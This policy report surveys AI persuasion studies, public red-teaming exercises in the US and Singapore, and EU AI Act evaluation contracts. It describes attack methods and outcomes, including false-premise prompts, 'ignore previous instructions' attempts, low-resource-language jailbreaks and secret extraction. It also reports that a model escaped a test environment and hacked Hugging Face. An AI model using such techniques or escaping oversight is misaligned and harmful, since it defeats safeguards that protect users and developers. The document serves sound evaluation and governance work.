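The participants in the persuasion experiments were paid volunteers. Some people answer online surveys carelessly or agree with whatever they are asked, and Pew Research Center (2026) used a survey of 11,114 American volunteers to test ways of screening them out. Carelessness alone would rarely create a difference between randomly assigned groups, but participants who guess the purpose of a study might report a change of mind just to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that a wish to please is hard to reconcile with effects that last for months. This is a fair answer for the part of the effect that lasted, but most of the effect faded.

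In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the contest with human persuaders, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also could not detect any effect of AI on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

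The number of people who would hold such conversations matters as much as the effect on each person. Suppose a campaign persuades 5% of voters to have one conversation each, and their opinions move by 12.9 points. Average opinion across the electorate would then move by about 0.6 points, or by less than 0.1 if the effect had faded to 1.9 points by polling day. Rival campaigns might also cancel each other out. But people could talk to AI models many times before an election, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

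The researchers accept much of this. The *Science* study says it is unclear whether people would choose to have long political discussions with AI outside a survey, though it notes that participants stayed much longer than they had to. This shows people can find such conversations interesting once they have started, but these participants had already agreed to take part in a paid study.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to exchange text messages with the public. When *Science* published the earlier study, AISI said there was little evidence of large-scale malicious AI persuasion. Ordinary use may matter more, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and mostly nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. AISI found that people who used chatbots to find political information learned about as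 much as people who searched the internet themselves.

Some readers, such as Stafford in *Language models are persuasive, and that's a good thing*, welcome the results because voters might end up better informed if models persuade them with evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that this could happen, but it depends on whether the claims are true and on what the AI conversation replaces. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no connection with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

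A few minutes a day with a research chatbot is too little exposure to show how attachment develops in people who spend hours with AI companions, and no ethics board would let researchers assign vulnerable people to such heavy use. Studies of real users can observe heavy use but lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that companionship use predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants returned, and the researchers corrected for this statistically. That correction does not rule out the possibility that unhappy people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot for company.

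### Use in policy

There is no documented link between these experiments and any change in British election law, online-safety rules or security policy. When the *Science* study came out, AISI called for safeguards to protect "users and democratic processes", but did not propose a particular law. The clearest connection with another part of government is a pilot study of how much AI models increase productivity in common office tasks, which AISI carried out alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit and published in February 2026.

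The NCSC could respond to AISI's hacking tests by telling organisations to review their defences, but the persuasion studies cast doubt on several of the obvious remedies. Banning campaigns from using personal data would remove little of AI's persuasive power, because personalisation added less than half a point. Controlling only the largest models would not be enough, since the researchers made a small open model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They place more emphasis on the accuracy of what models say, which they think will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the models, because audiences cannot reliably check it.

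## Public red-teaming exercises in the United States and Singapore

AISI's experiments measure how a model affects the average participant. The organisers of public red-teaming exercises are more interested in unusual cases. They invite many people to look for failures in AI systems and let them decide what to try, hoping they will find problems a developer's own testers would not think of.

Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, has helped governments run several of these exercises. In August 2023, it and two other groups held a contest with White House backing at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In autumn 2024 it worked with the US standards agency NIST on an exercise held first online and then at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. It then ran a challenge with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA held its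 next challenge in January 2026 with Terra Systems, a private security firm, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026).

| Exercise | Participants | Systems | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 hackers, students and others | 8 language models | 21 challenges, from false claims to hidden credit card numbers | 2,702 accepted failures |
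| NIST online round, September to October 2024 | 457 US residents enrolled | 3 language models | Make assistants for television, meals and travel break their rules | Risk scores for each assistant |
| CAMLIS, October 2024 | 30 to 40 (accounts differ) | 4 models or products | Cause harms in six categories from a NIST framework | 139 new ways round safeguards, according to press reports |
| Singapore, November to December 2024 | 54 specialists in person, over 300 people online | 4 language models | Draw out cultural stereotypes | 1,335 successes in the half-day in-person event |
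| Singapore, January 2026 | Over 80 people from 14 countries | Simulated apps | Seven challenges to extract protected data | Early observations, without a total |

### The DEF CON challenge

The eight models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers linked each challenge to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the White House's science office, which sponsored the event. Participants scored points for each success, and the top three won graphics processors worth $4,500 each.

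ITPro Today reports that the judges accepted 76% of submissions meant to show a model making arithmetic errors, 61% of those meant to show it inventing geography, and only 20% of those meant to show it excusing human rights abuses. Familiar tricks, such as asking the model to play an evil twin, mostly failed. Questions containing a false assumption worked better. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the model praised Qatar's iron reserves, though Qatar is not a significant producer. This finding is useful because ordinary users can make false assumptions without trying to trick the model.

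The organisers' report is less useful for judging any particular developer. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's summary, which says the data did not identify whose model produced each reply. Some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete products with extra layers of protection, so an average across all eight does not describe any of them well. Employees of Cohere and Google, two of the companies under test, helped write the report, and the organisers let all their partners review the text before publication. The report describes its analysis as independent, but readers cannot easily check this without knowing which company's model failed.

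The organisers shared the data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, according to *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023). Two months after the event, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful systems to red-team them and report the results. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) counts eight mentions of red-teaming in the order. The White House already favoured the method when it backed the contest, so the order is poor evidence that the results changed anyone's mind.

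### From a conversation to a finding

The conversation about Qatar would have gone through several stages before it counted as a finding. First, the participant had to decide that the model had failed and submit the conversation. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' summary of the data, reports that participants submitted 6,384 of their 17,469 conversations.

A judge then checked each submission against the rules of its challenge. For most kinds of misinformation, the judge had to be able to confirm the error on Wikipedia. The judges accepted 2,702 submissions, or 42%. The organisers report 45.39%, perhaps because they leave out ungraded submissions. Analysts then sorted the challenges into four groups: factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity.

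The last stage is working out how many different problems the accepted conversations contain. Suppose a second participant asks about Norway's banana exports and gets an equally confident answer. The judges would accept both conversations, but both show the same weakness, that the model goes along with false assumptions. But an analyst could reasonably count errors about trade and errors about history as separate problems if they needed different fixes. The 2,702 accepted conversations might therefore contain 20 problems or 1,000, depending on how finely the analyst divides them.

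### Why a count of failures is not a rate of harm

The judges accepted 42% of submissions, and these accepted submissions made up only about 15% of all conversations. A government can't use either figure to estimate how often the models fail in normal use, because the participants were trying to make them fail. The totals also depend on which challenges people enjoyed. Participants held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number and only 191 about "overcorrection", in which a model treats a majority group worse than a minority. Even if both problems were equally common, the first would have produced far more examples.

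Some results include the number of attempts. ITPro Today reports that participants told models 580 times to ignore their previous instructions and never succeeded. This is good evidence that the trick did not work on those models in 2023, but it does not cover other tricks or later models.

Estimating harm also requires knowing how many people will encounter a failure and how it will affect them. For example, red-teamers might make a meal-planning app fail 50 times by using elaborate stories that no customer would tell. Those failures could matter less than one in which a simple request for a nut-free dinner produces a recipe with peanuts. If 10,000 people a day made that request and the app failed one time in a hundred, it would give out 100 dangerous recipes a day. How many people fell ill would then depend on how many noticed the peanuts.

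AI Village, one of the organisers of the 2023 contest, accepts in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that single examples can show testers where to look but are not a proper evaluation. At the 2024 event, participants instead had to write reports on a model's flaws. The developer accepted or rejected each report, with independent experts to help settle disputes. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the new contest as "less flashy and more procedural". The change improves the evidence but probably puts off some of the newcomers who made the first event unusual.

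### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tried to avoid this problem by combining red-teaming with two other kinds of test in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In model testing, NIST gives an application a fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, and in field testing, they use it normally. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot with seven applications from five organisations.

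Humane Intelligence recruited the red-teamers for the online round, which was open to any adult living in the United States. They tried to make one application reveal how television series end, another suggest food that a user could not eat, and a third invent travel information. Each task stood in for something more serious, with the television endings, for instance, representing private or dangerous information. Using harmless substitutes made it safe to invite the public, but it weakens the conclusions, because developers try much harder to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon than from revealing how a series ends.

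NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* told participants that separate assessors would judge the results. NIST also asked participants how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, and their answers give a rough success rate for deliberate attacks. The next table gives example scores from NIST (2025) on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task, but the scores for a single application are informative.

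| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application did worst on a different kind of test. The television application scored worse with ordinary users than with attackers, largely because of how those users rated it. If NIST had relied on red-teaming alone, it would have underestimated the problems it found in two of the three applications.

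The assessors' judgements were also unstable. Before calibration, which usually means training assessors to apply the same standard, they recorded 185 violations of an application's rules, 445 cases without one and 111 in which they could not tell. The calibrated results contain 49 violations and 218 cases without one, so the share of violations among the clear answers fell from 29% to 18%. A different mix of conversations could explain part of the fall, but a government should find out how the assessors reached such figures before basing a rule on them.

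### The report NIST did not publish

The highest scorers from the online round went on to CAMLIS, where they worked in two teams. One of them wrote in *Red Teaming 2*, a blog post on the Williams College website, of being struck that developers "now need to worry about a humanities Ph.D." breaking their models. The teams were also asked to judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful for this kind of testing.

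The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on an investigation by the magazine WIRED, says the targets were Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatars and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Participants who wrote in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati got Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups. Participants also got other systems to reveal personal data or give advice on cyberattacks, and found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

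Humane Intelligence and NIST completed a report, but it was never published. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said it was already "very difficult" to release such studies under Biden. One participant suspected that officials disliked the report's connection with diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more focused on weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

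These explanations come mostly from anonymous people and may be guesses about other people's motives. A government could have good reason to withhold working attacks until developers had fixed the flaws, but that would justify only a delay or some redactions, and none of the people quoted gave it as the reason. The affected companies had staff at the event who could learn from it directly, but other developers and the public could not. Outsiders also cannot check how the teams decided that 139 methods were new and different from one another.

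Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise a year later in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, but they do not give its results and refer only to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". Several of them, including Chowdhury, worked for Humane Intelligence. Their caution suggests that the non-profit did not feel free to publish on its own, whatever its agreement with the government said.

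In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for similar red-teaming tests, as The Decoder points out, but also told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. NIST published the separate ARIA pilot report that November. CAISI, which halted its public reports in 2026, has also released *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which gives results from a larger contest on the security of AI agents, with over 400 participants and 250,000 attempted attacks.

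### Singapore's challenges

IMDA published its method, results and a list of limitations within months of its 2024 challenge. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* says that institutes in nine Asian countries helped choose the in-person participants, who were specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology. University of Tokyo (2024) reports that Japan sent six people, including at least one from its own AI Safety Institute.

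Before the event, specialists from each country agreed on the most important kinds of bias there. India added caste and South Korea added physical appearance to the nine categories that the other countries chose from. Participants then used English and a regional language to question Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and SEA-LION, a model built for South-East Asia. They had to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the models. They scored higher for covering several kinds of bias and for not repeating themselves. Trained annotators judged the models' replies using a guide to borderline cases.

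In 86% of the successful attempts, a single prompt was enough. Flattering questions worked particularly well, which a safety team that tested only hostile questions would have missed. For example, when participants asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people, the models gave a stereotyped answer, though a model might have been more careful if asked about the ugliest.

IMDA also reports that 69% of the successes were in regional languages and 31% in English, and suggests that the models' safeguards may be weaker outside English. That is plausible, but the split alone is not enough to establish it, because it also depends on how many prompts participants wrote in each language. There were about 926 successes in regional languages and 409 in English. If participants had written 1,500 prompts of each kind, the models would have failed 62% of the time in regional languages and 27%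 in English. With 2,000 regional prompts and 1,000 English ones, the failure rates would have been 46% and 41%. IMDA accepts that the participants' own language skills influenced the result and calls its findings "indicative signals".

The 2026 challenge moved from bias to data leaks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes seven simulated apps, each protecting a secret piece of text. Because a participant either obtained the text or did not, the organisers no longer needed annotators to decide what counted as harmful. One participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the secret out of an app in English. The same app revealed it immediately when asked in Khmer whether it knew any "special words". IMDA suggests that the model, trained on less Khmer than English, did not connect "special words" with the information it was supposed to protect. This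 is a single case, and the apps sometimes answered the same prompt differently, so testers would need to repeat both attempts many times to measure the difference.

Singapore has used its exercises as a starting point for more systematic tests. Because human red-teaming takes so much labour, IMDA planned to turn the 2024 data into benchmarks, which are sets of questions that software can put to any new model. The web page for Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* also describes a joint evaluation with South Korea's institute, which gave AI agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. Some agents completed their task but mishandled sensitive data, so a test that only checked the finished work would have passed them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the Singapore institute has since run an evaluation with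 its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. The prompts are private, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are fair.

Neither country's exercises could provide much evidence about the most severe societal risks. Volunteers can recognize an insulting reply or a revealed secret, but only a virologist can tell whether instructions for making a pathogen are correct, and it would be reckless to ask the public to collect them. A few hours of conversation also could not reveal the kind of attachment that AISI measured over four weeks. Participants can show that Llama, when used in Gujarati, will discuss joining a terrorist group, but not whether a recruit would learn anything new from the answer.

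### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that works very differently from a public contest. Outside groups can supply a private dataset and a task, and developers can volunteer their models for testing. NIST keeps the data hidden from the developers and scores every model in the same way. Each model faces the same fixed set of questions, so NIST can calculate a true failure rate, at least for those questions.

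The programme began with three tests and results from one model. NIST (2026) lists the first tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks measure how well a model does useful work, and none tests for harmful behaviour. Outside groups could add such tests by offering different data. For example, a non-profit with Khmer prompts could propose a test of whether safeguards work in that language. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to accept only a few datasets at first, choosing them for their likely impact and how easy they are to add.

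NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores, so an outside group would depend on the agency to release the results, as Humane Intelligence depended on it in 2024. This time the road map promises a public leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty in its scores.

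## The European Commission's six contracts for assessing AI risks

NIST can score only the models that developers volunteer, but since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has too few specialists to test for every danger the law covers. The Commission has therefore hired outside assessors under six contracts, with a combined budget of about €9 million, to model the risks, build tests and keep officials informed.

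### The powers in the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which Gladstone's example would have made training illegal. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks themselves, and the AI Office checks that they do.

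Article 89 of the Act allows the office to monitor compliance. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 92*, the office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before evaluating a model. Any request for access must give reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

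All these powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, about 66 times the budget for all six contracts.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, as well as any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the testers do. If a developer appears to have broken the law and serious damage could follow, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings.

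In principle, this solves the access problem that hampered AISI and METR in 2026. The Commission could have demanded the access that both lacked if the Act covered the models, but it would still have needed people who knew how to use it.

### The tender and its winners

Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit. Both unit figures are far below the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues estimated public AI auditing would need. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the office probably needs more outside help with biology or psychology than with hacking.

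The Commission put the work out to tender in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total budget as €9,080,000, divided into six lots. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that bids were due on 25 August 2025 and that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The table lists each lot's budget and the organisations that have publicly confirmed their part or appear in procurement records.

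| Lot | Budget | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | – |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR, EquiStamp, Epoch AI |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark; academics from Leiden and Oxford |
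| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | – |

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes how the partners on the weapons lot divide the work. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, contributes red-teaming. SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI builds risk models. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, helps with threat models. Nemesys Insights provides expertise on the weapons, and EquiStamp engineers the tests.

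According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), the loss-of-control contractors include METR and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI developments. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, works on sociotechnical risks with partners such as TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and Algorithm Audit, which examines software for bias. The winners' announcements do not name the contractors for cyber offence or the agent software, or the leader of the manipulation lot.

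The winners are mostly specialists in AI or in a particular danger. Some work on more than one lot, and EquiStamp and FAR.AI are each on two. DSIT also hired SaferAI, one of the winners, to review AISI's methods of assessing risk. Sharing experts spreads good methods quickly, but it could also lead Britain and the EU to make the same mistake at the same time.

### From workshops to thresholds

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets similar tasks for the contractors on the five risk lots. They first hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and matching thresholds. A scenario is much like the threat model behind a capability evaluation, and a threshold is the level of risk or ability at which officials should respond.

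It makes sense to do this before building any tests. An evaluator who starts with a test that is easy to build may end up arguing about what its scores mean. Choosing a threshold early also makes it harder for officials to change it once they learn whose model has crossed it.

The thresholds could also help the AI Office judge whether a developer accepts too much risk. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The code leaves them considerable freedom to define their own levels of acceptable risk, so the AI Office needs independent thresholds to compare those levels against.

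### A worked risk model

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups a year attempt a certain kind of fraud. Without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim €5 million. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × €5 million, or €100 million a year. The next table shows what happens when the assumptions change. All the figures are invented.

| Assumption | Successful frauds | Yearly loss | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
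| No AI: 1,000 groups, 2% succeed | 20 | €100 million | – |
| AI raises success to 3% | 30 | €150 million | €50 million |
| AI raises success to 6% | 60 | €300 million | €200 million |
| AI raises success to 3% and attracts 500 more groups | 45 | €225 million | €125 million |

If the experts think the success rate with AI could be anywhere between 2% and 6%, the added loss is between zero and €200 million. As the last row shows, a model that makes a fraud easier may not only help existing criminals but also attract people who would never have tried it. Tests of the model's skill cannot measure how many people that would be.

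Suppose the AI Office has decided to act if the added loss exceeds €60 million. The experts consider 3% the most likely success rate, with a probability of one half, and give 2% and 6% a quarter each. The most likely added loss is €50 million, which is below the threshold, but the average is 0.5 × €50 million + 0.25 × €0 + 0.25 × €200 million, or €75 million, which is above it. Whether the office acts therefore depends on which figure officials compare with the threshold. They should choose both the figure and the threshold at the workshop.

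More research would not easily narrow the range. An experiment would need about 3,800 attempts in each group to tell a 3% success rate from a 2% one by the usual statistical conventions, and the people making the attempts would have to resemble real fraudsters. AISI's average uplift study was to have 200 participants in total.

The risk from weapons is harder to model than the risk from fraud. Banks and police forces record thousands of frauds a year, so modellers can check their starting figures. Biological attacks are so rare that nobody can tell from the record whether the yearly chance of a catastrophic one is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If such an attack would cause €1 trillion of damage, the expected yearly loss, leaving out any effect of AI, is €1 billion at the higher probability and €100 million at the lower.

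### Turning test scores into probabilities

The fraud example assumed that AI raised the success rate to 3%. A real risk model needs a way to derive such figures from an AI model's test results. SaferAI has published nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that attempt this. Each one divides an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. SaferAI asks experts to estimate how access to an AI model that can solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage.

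SaferAI collected some of these estimates from a Delphi panel and others from language models told to answer as experts would. A computer then draws a value from the range for each factor, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. Officials can use the resulting spread of possible losses to see how likely the loss is to exceed a threshold.

The calculation is sound, but it is weakest where the experts turn a score into a probability. If a new model solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks, up from 40% for the old one, an expert who thinks that most victims have good defences might raise their estimate of the fraudsters' success rate from 2% to 2.5%. Another expert might raise it to 5%. In the invented example, AI adds €25 million to the loss by the first estimate and €150 million by the second. Neither expert can point to many earlier cases in which somebody measured both a rise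 in scores and the crimes that followed, and by the time such data exist, criminals will be using newer models.

Adding more experts does not solve this, since they all lack the same evidence. Simulated experts add even less, because the language models behind them learn from much of the same writing as the human experts.

SaferAI's researchers accept that their estimates are very uncertain, but argue that publishing detailed figures helps experts find exactly where they disagree. This is an advantage over simply rating a risk "high". If the AI Office applies the same assumptions to two AI models, an expert's general pessimism will affect both results, so the comparison may be reliable even when the figures in euros are not. But a court deciding whether the Commission was right to withdraw a model would have good reason to question those figures.

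### Private tests and expert baselines

After the workshops, the contractors build new tests that only the Commission can use and fit existing public tests into the same framework. The new tests have to stay private to be useful. But a closed model runs on the developer's own computers, which could record every question the first time a test is used, so the power to turn off logging is important for keeping the tests private.

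The existing tests include SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. In results published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly. Virologists who could use the internet averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, and o3 did better than 94% of them. The scores are low partly because many questions have several correct statements, and a person or model must select all of them and no others to get the question right.

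The expert baseline shows that o3 could often answer a written question about laboratory work better than a specialist. A risk model also needs evidence on whether an untrained person could follow the answer. In the small Active Site trial, AI gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. An assessor who inferred a high probability of an attack from the test score alone would be ignoring this result.

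SecureBio (2026), which also has a contract with CAISI in the United States, plans to write tests for biological scenarios that existing tests do not cover, and to run more studies comparing models with human experts. Once every new model beats every expert, SecureBio will need harder tests, just as AISI needed harder hacking tests.

### Assessments and briefings

The contractors must also write a standard procedure for assessing a model and a template for reporting the results. These may stay in use longer than the tests. Officials will want to compare a model released in 2026 with one released in 2028, which is possible only if the assessors gave both models the same tools, time and number of attempts, or at least recorded the differences.

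The AI Office can then order more complex evaluations, including red-teaming and uplift studies. FAR.AI, for example, will test how far AI could help people acquire CBRN weapons. The contractors also regularly brief the office on new models, safeguards, incidents and ways to elicit more of a model's capabilities.

These briefings should help avoid a problem with the National Academies' study of AI and biology, which needed qualifying within months of publication. The CBRN contract lasts three years and the sociotechnical project runs to the end of 2028, so contractors can tell the office about new techniques soon after learning of them and adjust the scenarios. There is no public record of any briefing, risk model or threshold from the contracts so far, so outsiders cannot tell whether the work is keeping up with new techniques.

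### The Scientific Panel

The Commission also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. They advise on which models pose a systemic risk and how to evaluate them, and their fields include cyber offence, risk assessment and the measurement of computing power, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PIs Sahar & Maksym join EU AI Act* (2026). Unlike the contractors, the panel has a legal right to raise concerns without being asked. It can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which is one of the grounds for starting an evaluation under Article 92.

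The Commission does not have to run a selection procedure to appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. It pays them for tasks that the AI Office requests. Members must be independent of AI developers, but LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reports that the Commission dropped an earlier draft's broader condition that they have no conflicts of interest. The broader condition might have excluded many of the best candidates. The narrower rule still excludes the most serious conflict, but it allows people with other interests, such as an adviser to a campaign group that wants stricter rules.

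The panel would be a good body to check the contractors' work. Its members could examine a private test under a duty of confidentiality and tell the public whether they thought it was sound, without revealing the questions.

### Money and secrecy

The budget of €9.08 million over three years, or about €3 million a year, is small for the range of work. AISI's contracts with Rethink Priorities and Prolific could together cost more than the full €9.08 million. The CBRN lot has about €600,000 a year for four kinds of weapon, less than DSIT committed to one ten-month series of uplift studies. Persuasion experiments as large as AISI's, with careful follow-up, could easily use up the €1.2 million for harmful manipulation and leave nothing for workshops or briefings.

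The AI Office has its own staff and can use evidence from developers and other governments, so the contracts do not have to pay for everything. The money should be enough for good scenarios and some useful tests, but it is unlikely to cover many large experiments on people, which provide some of the best evidence on manipulation and on whether models help novices.

Hiring outside experts also does not fix a general shortage of experts. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the Act, told a conference in 2025 that regulators needed "real experts" to oversee AI companies. He was speaking mainly about the member states, which he said were losing such people to better-paid technology jobs, but the AI Office competes for the same people.

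Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because outsiders cannot criticise a test they cannot see. If a test contains bad questions, the AI Office could take action over a safe model or clear a dangerous one, and the public would not know why.

The Commission must show a developer facing a fine the documents behind its preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed, and give the developer at least 21 days to respond. Outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer can see more of the file, though the Commission may withhold its own confidential documents. Nobody has a similar right to challenge a decision not to act against a model. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing its scenarios, its scoring rules and a few retired questions from each test, except where these would help someone build a weapon.

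### Assessors who work with developers

METR shows how hard it is to find an experienced assessor with no ties to AI companies. It accepts no money from these companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Only a small part of its income comes from the AI Office. But it uses a large amount of free computing credit to run models, and its work depends on good relations with the companies that release them.

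METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) records that METR had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments. Sol was one of the models that broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. If the AI Office investigated Sol for loss of control, it might seek advice from METR, which had already published a judgement on the model. METR would know Sol unusually well, but it would also have some reason to defend that judgement, even though OpenAI had not paid it.

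Under the Commission's July regulation, before appointing an independent expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares staff, management or resources with the developer, and whether it has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The free credit could count as a shared resource, and an access agreement could count as a contract even if no money changed hands. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. The developer can object to an expert, which might protect it from a biased assessor but could also help it get rid of a strict one.

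It is unclear how far these rules apply to the six contracts. The Commission awarded them before it adopted the regulation, and much of the work is building tools and giving advice. An uplift study on a particular developer's model, however, looks much more like the evaluations that the regulation covers. The safest course would be to let contractors with ties to developers design scenarios and tests, but to leave the judgement on a particular model to AI Office staff or to panel members with no connection to it.

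Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice and is now designing a toolkit for checking compliance with the AI Act. It understands the code better than most, but may be slow to notice when a rule it helped draft does not work.

### Categories that are hard to measure

Sociotechnical risks are the widest of the five categories, covering bias, discrimination, threats to free speech and harm to health that builds up across a society. Unlike most CBRN scenarios, which end in a recognisable event such as an attack, discrimination may occur without one, and it may have many causes besides the AI model.

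Suppose a test finds that a model marks identical job applications two points lower out of 100 when the applicant has a foreign name. The test is easy to run and the result is clearly bad, but to decide whether it is a systemic risk, an assessor would have to know how many employers use the model, how often two points decide who gets an interview, and whether the recruiters it replaces were more or less biased. Testing the model would reveal few of these facts. IMDA's exercises in Asia also found that the most important stereotypes differed from country to country, and the EU's €1.2 million budget has to cover 27 countries and 24 official languages.

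Sociotechnical risks also have less support in law. The Code of Practice requires every developer following its safety chapter to assess risks from CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It does not list sociotechnical risks as a group, though developers are supposed to consider threats to fundamental rights and public health when they look for other risks. A contractor's finding about bias may therefore be harder to turn into a demand on a developer.

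Loss of control has a similar problem, although it is in the code. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that policymakers lack a shared understanding of what the term means in practice. The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was a loss of control if the term means that an AI system did something serious that its developer had not authorised and did not stop in time. If it means that nobody can regain control, there has been no such case. A threshold based on the broad meaning might require the AI Office to act several times a year, while one based on the narrow meaning might be reached only when it is too late to act. The contractors will probably need several thresholds, with a different response to each.

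### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

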